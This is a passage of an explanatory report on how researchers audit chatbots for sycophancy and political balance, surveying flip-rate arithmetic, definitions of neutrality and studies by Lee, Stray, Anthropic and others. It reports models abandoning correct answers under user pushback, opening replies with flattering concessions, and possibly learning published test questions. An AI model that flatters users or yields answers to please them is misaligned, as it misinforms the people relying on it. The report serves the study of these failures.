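| Right at first | 80 (sycophancy) | 720 (justified firmness) |
| Wrong at first | 90 (correction) | 110 (uncorrected error) |

The overall flip rate is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%, but only the 80 abandoned right answers count as harmful yielding. The chatbot gave up 10% of its right answers and corrected 45% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 80% to 81%. A second chatbot with the same initial accuracy and flip rate might change right and wrong answers equally often. It would lose 136 right answers and correct 34 wrong ones, so its accuracy would fall to about 70%.

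Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If a is the accuracy before pushback, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Pushback improves accuracy only if a < c/(c + k). For the first chatbot, the threshold is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If its initial accuracy were 90%, with the same k and c, pushback would lower its accuracy because it would have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

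Lee tested four small open models and found that the results depended on how much they could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. An auditor who cuts replies short may therefore mistake interrupted reasoning for a failure to correct errors. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to leading chatbots.

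The cells do not show why an answer changed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy" and one from right to wrong "regressive". The first label fits if the model deferred to a user who happened to be correct, but not if it checked its work. Huang and Zhang looked for this difference in arithmetic problems. Under most kinds of civil pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without pushback. At least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

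The "kept" cells can also include flattering replies. In Lee's study, OLMo-2 7B usually kept its right answers but opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", which would misinform a voter who read only the first line.

### Revising an answer in the face of evidence

A bare "are you sure?" contains little information, but a user may also quote the relevant law. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to say how far a model should move. For two possible answers, A and B, the rule is

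new odds of A = old odds of A × (chance of this message if A is right / chance of this message if B is right)

Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident that the answer is A rather than B, which is odds of 4 to 1. If users are one and a half times as likely to question a wrong answer as a right one, a challenge that gives no reason lowers the odds to 4/1.5, or about 73% confidence. The chatbot should keep its answer and perhaps check it. If the user instead pastes a passage of state law that would be 20 times as likely to turn up if B were right, the odds fall to 4/20, or about 17% confidence, and the chatbot should switch to B. A simple sycophancy test would reward it for stubbornly keeping A.

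Auditors rarely know these likelihoods, and the *BASIL* datasets did not include true values for them. Auditors can instead follow the same answer with a bare challenge in one conversation, a genuine official source in another and an invented source in a third. A reliable chatbot should shift its answer much more for the genuine source than for the challenge. Its response to the invented source is harder to grade. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used a language model to write false rebuttals with convincing justifications and citations, and a chatbot without web search has no sure way to detect them. If it changes its answer, the cause may be gullibility rather than a tendency to please the user. A chatbot with search should look up the source before changing its answer.

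Developers also need both halves of the test, because a fix for sycophancy can make a model less likely to correct its mistakes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and useful updating rely on partly overlapping components of a model. Lee saw this trade-off when adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it stick to its answers, in a version of the test that allowed no reasoning. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

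## Defining political balance and testing it with people on opposing sides

A chatbot is sycophantic if it defends voter identification laws to their supporters and attacks them to their opponents. Giving everybody the same answer avoids that fault, but the answer may still favour one side. To test for this, an auditor has to decide what counts as a fair answer, and the same text can be fair under one available definition and unfair under another.

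### Five definitions of balance

The table applies five definitions of political balance to the question of whether voters should have to show photo identification. For each definition, the last column gives a response that would pass the test and still serve voters badly.

| Definition | What the auditor checks | A poor response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Whether the chatbot gives equal help with an essay for the laws and an essay against them | A refusal to write either essay |
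| No perceived slant | Whether readers think the answer favours one party | "This is a complex question", with no arguments |
| Coverage of all reasonable views | Whether people who hold each view find it in the answer | A full list of views, then a recommendation that always suits one party |
| Equal approval from opposing sides | Whether supporters and opponents approve equally, and as much as possible | Two persuasive cases built on invented turnout figures |
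| Match with public opinion | Whether the chatbot takes each position as often as the public does | A one-sided case for the laws in most conversations, and a one-sided case against them in the rest |

Equal treatment is the easiest to test, because the auditor only has to compare a chatbot's answers with each other. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call it uniform neutrality and write it as

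M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system, x is a request, and K and L are different facts about the user, such as living in a liberal or a conservative state. They extend the idea to topics, so that a chatbot asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express much the same sentiment as when asked about Barack Obama. Some developers' automated tests use this definition. It leaves open whether either answer is any good, since two equally feeble essays would count as equal treatment.

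A chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second figure, which it calls validity (a different use of the word from the validity of a test):

coverage = views in both the answer and the reference list / views in the reference list

validity = views in both the answer and the reference list / views in the answer

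The reference list contains the views that people support or consider defensible. Suppose it has four views on voter identification: require a photo, require one but issue it free, accept documents without a photo, or rely on signatures. An answer that presents three of these and two views that nobody holds has a coverage of 3/4 and a validity of 3/5. Neither figure measures which policy the chatbot would recommend. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, describes a model that always mentions both sides' arguments but picks the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose.

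A model can match the spread of public opinion only across many answers to the same question. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term distributional pluralism for a model whose answers reflect the spread of opinion in some population. If 75% of Americans supported voter identification laws, such a model would support them in about 75 of 100 conversations. This is useful when researchers want a model to stand in for survey respondents, but a voter who asks once sees only one answer. An auditor would also have to decide whether the answers should match opinion in the voter's state or in the whole country.

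Experts could make the judgement instead. *NewsBench* (2026), the paper on the news benchmark described earlier, defines neutrality by editorial rules that specialists drew from journalism, government and political institutions. It does not claim that these rules are the only or best definition.

### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be completely neutral. A standard of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favours some views. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position. For example, requiring photo identification but issuing it free is a third policy, which both camps may oppose. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because it favours the stronger side, here whichever side wrote the state's current law. An auditor could also never confirm complete neutrality, because nobody can foresee all of an answer's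 political consequences or be certain of a developer's intentions.

There are technical obstacles too. The texts a model learns from have political leanings, and so do the people who rate its answers during training. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a model with no lean on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular voter.

These arguments rule out a perfect score, but an auditor can still establish that one answer is fairer than another. Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

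| Approach | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Can keep people from learning things they need, such as their rights |
| Offer related facts without answering | Frustrates users, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Present all reasonable views | Produces long answers and risks false balance |
| Answer, and label the slant | Leaves the slant in place |
| Treat all users and topics alike | Ignores what a particular user needs |
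| Mirror each user's politics | Reinforces what people already believe |
| Publish the system's leanings | Users may be swayed even when they know about them |
| Rely on a market of differently biased systems | Confuses people with contradictory answers |

A developer cannot pursue all eight at once. For example, mirroring each user's politics conflicts with treating all users alike, and an auditor testing for sycophancy would count the mirroring as a fault.

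False balance means presenting opposing positions as equally credible when the evidence for one is much stronger. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes an extreme case in *AI’s Political Architecture*. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini's response left the judgment to the individual. Google quickly fixed that response, but the general problem is harder to fix. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that if one side's sources are less accurate, giving both sides equal space can introduce misinformation.

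The researchers also found models hedging where they wanted a direct answer. In one test, they turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several perspectives on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. The researchers call their choice of desired response subjective, and someone who thinks the extent of these rights is debatable might prefer Claude's answers. The response labels are also imprecise, because GPT-4o assigned them and human checkers agreed with 75% of those in a small sample.

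An auditor can separate a question's facts from its values, as in the earlier breakdown of the voter identification question, and ask for balance only on the values. This reduces the risk of rewarding false balance.

### Asking readers which side an answer favours

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer ran the best-known test of perceived slant, reported in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans pairs of answers without the models' names and asked them to judge the answers' partisan slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations.

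Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which respondents on average could not tell from neutral. Partisan suspicion could explain why Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but not why Democrats saw a slant towards their own side.

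One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated a case for abolition based on fairness and the value of human life, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Readers placed this answer on the left. A Google model's answer included strong arguments for both positions and the fact that the states remain divided, and readers judged it neutral.

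In a rerun with models released by late summer 2025, readers judged Grok the most left-leaning, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to make it politically neutral. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted. This is some evidence that people don't only want a chatbot to agree with them, but respondents were judging answers to standard questions, not to questions they had asked themselves.

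Westwood and colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance, which reduced the perceived slant. The new answers contained more words such as "complex" and "careful". Readers may have rated them as less slanted because they were fairer or just because they were vaguer, and a slant rating cannot distinguish between the two. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) addresses this problem in automated training by scoring each answer separately for slant and for substance, so that a model gains nothing by being noncommittal. A survey could do the same by asking readers whether the answer told them anything useful.

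Hall acknowledges two further limits. Readers may find a false answer neutral or a true one slanted, so the method needs a separate fact check. Careful answers that avoid taking sides may also favour the status quo, which is itself a kind of slant. On voter identification, for example, an answer that stresses how hard the question is gives readers little reason to want the current law changed.

### Counting the views that an answer covers

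Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured coverage by asking people whether they could find their own view in an answer. Their OvertonScore takes its name from the Overton window, the range of positions that count as reasonable in public debate. For each question,

coverage = views that the answer represents / all views in the window

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. The researchers didn't write the list of views themselves. They recruited 1,208 people, chosen to resemble the US population, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Fifteen of the questions came from the perceived-slant study, and 45 dealt with broader values such as work, religion and family.

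For each question, participants wrote down their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements written by other participants. A computer program grouped people who had voted alike, and each group was counted as holding one view. An answer covered a view if the group holding it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

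The program found six views on gun control. In the researchers' illustration, an answer represents only the call for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it raises the score to 0.66. Weighting limits the penalty for leaving out a very rare opinion, but it protects small groups less than the unweighted score does.

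Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, where 1 is full coverage. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better, with 0.53.

These low scores partly reflect the rating question, which asked to what extent "your perspective" appeared in the answer. Someone who found their view fairly stated in one paragraph out of six might give the answer a 3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a different question when an AI model predicts the ratings. The model judges whether the answer contains at least one perspective that matches the user's view. The groups were also small, since about 60 people answered each question and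 the political questions produced 9.6 groups on average. A typical group had about six members, and the group with the mixed position on gun control would have had about three.

The same model can do well in one of the two human studies and badly in the other. OpenAI's o4-mini was the second most slanted model in the study by Westwood and colleagues, but it had the highest coverage of the eight models, 0.36, on the 15 questions that the studies share. Across the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to be perceived as more slanted; the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a general trade-off, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.89 to 0.50. But o4-mini's results show that an auditor can't substitute one score for the other.

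The explanation Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest is that a bland, centrist answer may look neutral because it omits the views that would reveal a lean, while an answer with more views gives readers more to react to. A chatbot that says only that voter identification involves "security and access" might score well on slant but badly on coverage. Setting out four policies and the reasons for each would raise its coverage score, but a reader might think it favoured the party whose arguments seemed stronger.

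### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed maximum equal approval in 2025 partly to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality rule, under which the main parties to a dispute should agree that an article presents their views accurately. He rejected the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind. Such a chatbot would have to hide the best facts and arguments, since these are the most likely to persuade people.

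Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition and tested it on a large scale. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval scores that two opposing sides give to an answer. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

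y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

In theory, small changes of wording can shift approval a little either way, so the frontier is roughly a continuous curve and crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point. In practice, researchers can only compare the answers they have tested, and the rule can then give odd results. Suppose two answers on the frontier score (0.50, 0.60) and (0.75, 0.58). The rule selects the first because its gap is smaller, although the second scores 0.25 higher with one side and only 0.02 lower with the other. An alternative rule would select the second, because it favors the answer with the highest score from its less satisfied side. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data and found that the choice between them made little difference.

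Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 disputed US policies, including abortion, gun control, deportation and school vouchers, but not voter identification. For each issue, they chose a standard polling question to divide people into two sides. They also collected ten questions per issue based on Reddit posts, two at each of five points from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One neutral question asked whether abortion should be legal, while a hostile one asked how a $15 minimum wage "benefits anyone".

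Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote a case for the policy, a case against it, and a two-sided answer. The two-sided answer had a brief opening, shorter versions of both cases at equal length, and a closing on the trade-offs. The researchers varied which side came first, and they removed bold type and headings so that formatting would not affect approval.

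The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the approval statement, scored from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement, with 0.5 for neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 for agreement. A score of 0.68 means that the average rating was closer to "agree" than to the midpoint, not that 68% of readers approved.

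The table gives the averages over all 20 issues. The last two columns show how often each kind of answer was on the frontier for an issue, and how often it had maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, two-sided | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
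| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

Treating the averages as scores on a single issue shows how the definition works. GPT's default answer has a gap of 0.12 in favour of liberals, but it is on the frontier because the only answer liberals like better, the liberal case, scores much lower with conservatives. Grok's default answer has a gap of only 0.01, the same as the two-sided answer, but it is not on the frontier because the two-sided answer scores 0.08 higher with each side. Among the answers on the frontier, the two-sided one has the smallest gap.

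Grok's near-equal averages also hide differences between issues. It leaned liberal on abortion and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. Stray and colleagues report that on a typical issue, the score from Grok's less satisfied side was 0.56. The gap between two scores equals their sum minus twice the lower one, so Grok's average gap, ignoring direction, was about 0.60 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.09. That is close to Claude's and Gemini's gaps, while the same calculation for the two-sided answer gives about 0.03. An auditor who published only the overall averages would make Grok look more balanced than readers would have found it on most issues.

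The results for single issues are less certain than the overall averages. Each kind of answer had about 186 readers per issue, or roughly 93 on each side. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, each side's average has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could decide which of two similar answers has the smaller gap. Over all 20 issues, the standard error falls below 0.01.

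Partisans approved of two-sided answers only slightly less than answers that argued their own side. Conservatives' approval was 0.74 for the conservative case and 0.68 for the two-sided answer, and liberals' approval was also 0.06 lower for the two-sided answer than for the liberal case. When the researchers asked whether an answer was fair instead of whether people approved of it, the drop was 2% or less. Approval was also correlated with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. A chatbot could therefore present both sides without losing most partisan users, if they react to it over time as they did to a single answer.

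The researchers produced the two-sided answer by giving the model both positions and having it write a full case for each before combining them, help that an ordinary chatbot would lack. They tested this format only with GPT-5.4, so the table doesn't show that GPT gives more balanced answers than its rivals. GPT's default answer, the one most like what a user would receive, had the largest gap of the five. Approval fell when the question was emotionally or politically charged, so an audit that used only calm, survey-style wording would overstate how well a chatbot handles real users.

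### Objections to approval as a standard

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. Both sides might approve of an answer on voter identification that gave each of them an invented turnout figure supporting its view. Stray and colleagues reply that they chose disputes about values, and that most factual disputes in politics are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would tend to make the highest-scoring answers more accurate.

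They present that last point as a hypothesis for future work, and it is doubtful where neither side knows the facts. Only about 6% of participants who disliked a default answer mentioned factual errors, as did 4% of those who disliked a two-sided one. The answers may have contained few errors, or participants may have missed them. An auditor should therefore check an answer's claims before asking people whether they approve of it.

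Some readers object to including the other side at all. One participant rejected the two-sided answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided answer than for the conservative one. The corresponding drop among liberals was 14% on shifting police funds to social services. Because both sides had a paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers disapproving of the other side's inclusion. But paragraphs of equal length can differ in strength, and some readers may have felt that the AI had argued their case badly.

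The definition can also reward the less tolerant side. Suppose supporters of voter identification laws give a fair two-sided answer 0.70 and opponents give it 0.58, because many opponents don't want to read the case for the laws. To equalise approval, the chatbot would have to rewrite the answer in the opponents' favour. The pressure to equalise approval, which discourages misleading arguments, would then discourage legitimate ones too. In the study this effect was probably small on most issues, since the average approval gap between the sides was about 0.03 for the two-sided answer without such rewriting. An auditor can look for the effect by asking people who disapprove whether they object to how the answer describes the other side's view or to the view being included at all.

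Of the readers who disliked a two-sided answer, 10% complained of false balance, compared with 6% of those who disliked a default answer. But readers disliked only 4% of two-sided answers and 7% of default answers, so the complaint arose in about 0.4% of readings in both cases. These figures leave out people with milder objections.

Another criticism is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing order. Someone who believes that voter identification laws keep poor people from voting may think it unfair to give the laws' supporters an equal hearing. Stray and colleagues answer that their method gives extra weight to minorities. If 75% of people support a law and 25% oppose it, each opponent's approval counts three times as much as each supporter's. They add that the two sides often disagree about which of them has more power, and that a chatbot that openly favours one side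 will lose the other's trust. They accept that weighting the two sides unequally may sometimes be right.

They give a similar reply to the worry that a two-sided answer can spread dangerous ideas. They argue that an idea with enough believers to cause a public controversy is already widespread, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

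The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 when conservatives proved hard to recruit. The sample was mostly female, with an average age of 40. Age, sex and ethnicity had little effect on approval, so correcting for them would probably not change the results much. But conservatives who join a paid research site may differ from other conservatives in other ways, such as how much they trust AI. All participants were in the United States, and they judged answers to other people's questions.

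The choice of sides is the hardest part to defend. PARETO divides people by issue instead of by party. This suits the data because most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty fitted the usual left-right division especially poorly. But the study allows only two sides per issue. Someone who would accept voter identification laws if the documents were free would have to join one side or the other, and the scores could change with the wording used to sort people.

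Stray and colleagues suggest using opinion data to identify the sides. An auditor would first decide how many positions an answer has room for, then use a clustering method that guarantees that any like-minded group above a certain size has a position that represents it. With room for four positions and a survey of 1,000 people, the threshold would be 250 people. This rule includes a view because enough people hold it, regardless of how strong its arguments are. The auditor still has to choose the number of positions and the population to survey. For voter identification, the auditor could score the same answers with two, three and four sides, and report whether the same answer scores best each time.

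## Automated tests of political balance, and why their results conflict

Collecting judgements from thousands of readers is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers mostly test political balance with software. Some have the model fill in a political questionnaire. Others send it mirrored requests from opposing sides and compare the answers. Still others use an AI grader to look for signs of bias in the model's answers to open questions.

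Tests of political balance can give results that seem to conflict. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 95% for even-handedness. In June, the Washington Post asked the next version, Opus 4.8, a set of political questions, and 43% of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The model had changed slightly between the tests, but the tests also measured different things.

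### The Political Compass and other questionnaires

The Political Compass, an online test from 2001, asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 statements. It scores their answers from −10 to 10 on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers have often given it to a language model once, with one set of instructions, and reported that the model leaned left and libertarian.

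Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how much such results depend on how researchers give the test. They varied eight features, including the language, the wording of the instructions, the order and labels of the answer options, and the description of any political role they assigned to the model. These features allow 134,400 combinations, so they drew a representative spread of 300 for each model and role. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages.

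They also worked out the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, so each of those answers can shift it a lot, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so in roughly a third of attempts it would land more than 2 points from the centre and appear to have a political leaning.

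The order of the options can also create an apparent leaning. If the first option is "strongly disagree", a model that always picks the first option scores 4.36 points towards authoritarian, regardless of the statements. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by averaging the results from the original order with those from a version in which the options and their labels were reversed.

That correction also makes a model that ignores the statements score close to zero and look like a centrist. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but only half of its individual answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction, which is what chance would produce. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was about 70%. The larger models therefore had a real leaning on this test, but the smallest had no measurable position.

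Even for the larger models, the size of the leaning depended on the set-up. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. When the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option, an instruction to accept each statement's premise moved the social score 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end. Writing an answer first could also change the result, although the comparison between free text and multiple choice had only 12 exactly matched set-ups per model.

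A short role description had a much larger effect. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, −7.42 when told to answer as a Marxist, and 6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire. The same roles had only a modest effect on how models classified hate speech, smaller than the effect of model size or the group targeted. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's position on the compass predicts how it will handle other tasks.

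The statements also suit some countries better than others. The centre of the compass comes from a Western questionnaire from 2001 and may not match the middle of public opinion anywhere today. One remedy is to use local statements. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study that asked models to take positions on statements from the 2022 and 2026 candidate tests, quizzes that help voters compare candidates. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

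Local statements make the scale more meaningful, but the model still has to state an opinion, which many developers train their chatbots not to do. A voter who asks about photo identification usually wants the arguments or the rules, and a questionnaire doesn't test how well the chatbot explains either. Questionnaire results are more relevant when a user insists on a recommendation, or when software has to choose between policies without a person reading its reasons.

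### Anthropic's mirrored prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. The pairs cover nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes, requests for evidence and questions about the model's opinion.

An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main analysis, applies three criteria:

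- even-handedness: whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence;
- opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a qualification or counterargument;
- refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main score. Its results from November 2025 were:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt used |
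|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Grok's own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Claude.ai's own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Claude.ai's own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Llama's own |

The Claude models were tested with Claude.ai's system prompt, which included an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt (third column). Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available and acknowledges that they can make an appreciable difference, so part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may come from this instruction.

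The test scores answers in pairs, and a pair passes if the essays for the two sides are equally good. A model can therefore score 95% even if most of its individual answers are one-sided. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The rest presented one side without qualification, which is what a user who asks for a persuasive essay wants.

It is hard to judge whether two answers are balanced. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but avoided the request. The main test is also limited because it covers mainly US politics, examines one reply to one short prompt, and gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic.

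Claude's scores have since approached the maximum. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic published the next figures on October 14 in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site.

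If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs, a score of 99% means about 14 failed, compared with about 68 at 95%. However, The Stochastic Parrot found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the October result. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed and has made the test questions public, so later models may have learned to handle this particular kind of request. When every new model scores 99%, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

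The Stochastic Parrot ran its own 36 mirrored pairs, with a judge from outside Anthropic. Two of the Claude models passed between 34 and 36 of them. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, since a model with a true pass rate of about 90% could still pass all 36.

### What changes with the language and the topic

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) extended the mirrored method to 16 languages. Eleven models wrote for and against positions on 14 topics, and an AI judge compared 12,318 pairs of passages and rated 14.5% of them uneven. The failures were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs passed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics.

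All 11 models did worse on those three topics. When the judge found a pair uneven, it was 11.5 times as likely to favour the "pro" passage, which on climate change was the one supporting environmental policies. Some of that imbalance may be legitimate if the evidence for one side is stronger, but the test doesn't separate facts from values. An overall average also hides the pattern, because a model could fail a third of its pairs on immigration and still score above 90% if it did well on most other subjects.

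The pass rate depended heavily on the judge. Three AI judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs as even-handed. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Anthropic's table. The judges did agree on which topics were worst.

The researchers also measured where each model's "neutral" writing fell between opposing positions. For every combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten written to a neutral request. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sides, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. If Claude's neutral passages on immigration resembled its case for immigration more closely in Thai than in English, for example, its neutral point was closer to the pro-immigration side in Thai.

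Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, compared with 12% for the choice of model. No language generally produced more favourable answers than another, because the direction of the difference depended on the topic. An auditor therefore can't test a chatbot in English and apply a fixed correction for Spanish.

However, these percentages exclude about 88% of the total variation, which came from differences among the ten neutral passages within a single combination. Each passage was written in response to a differently worded prompt. Replacing one neutral word with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average, after correction for chance. Changing the model moved it by 0.085, and changing the language by 0.284. Because wording has this much effect, a single answer to one wording is weak evidence in any language.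 Some of the language effect could also come from the particular translations, since the researchers had only one set.

### How Poli-Bias separates bias from noise

Two answers from a language model always differ somewhat, even for reasons unrelated to politics. A grader who finds that one essay on voter identification is better than an essay arguing the opposite side may have found bias or just ordinary variation. Anthropic's score does not subtract this variation.

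Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, dealt with the problem by adding control pairs. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law in its treatment of another, then swapped only the countries' names. For example, Russia attacks Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacks Russia in the other. The models had to classify the violation, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. A fair model should treat the two versions alike.

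Half of the 32 country pairs were in conflict or political tension. The controls were pairs without a prominent recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and fictional pairs, such as Estrygon and Barataria. A model is very unlikely to have learned to favour one fictional country over another, so uneven treatment of these pairs shows how inconsistent the model is in general.

An AI judge compared 5,600 pairs of answers from seven open models. It scored how much the answers in each pair differed in loaded language, how serious they made the harm seem, depth of argument, the legal standards they applied and whom they held responsible. It gave each difference up to 3 points, for a maximum total of 15.

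All seven models were less even on the contested pairs than on the controls, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.53 on the contested pairs and 3.75 on the controls (lower is more even), so politics added 0.78 points. Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96 and 2.85, so politics added 2.11. Without the controls, an auditor would have seen only the similar scores on the contested pairs and concluded that the two models had similar political biases.

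The researchers also reworded the opening sentence of some prompts without swapping the country names, and this alone produced substantial differences between answers. Swapping the names added another 1.24 points for contested pairs and 0.57 for the controls, so only about half of the extra difference for contested pairs was specific to political conflict.

Refusals can distort the score in either direction. In 22.3% of contested pairs, Qwen3.5-122B dismissed the scenario as false for only one of the two countries, which raised its score. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on contested pairs, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions.

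An auditor could add similar controls to a test on voter identification. In one set, the auditor could request essays for and against an uncontested proposal, such as a new colour for the ballot envelope, and in another, make the same essay request twice in slightly different words. If 4% of these control pairs fail and 5% of the political pairs do, most of the political failures are probably noise.

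### OpenAI's five axes and the share of political traffic

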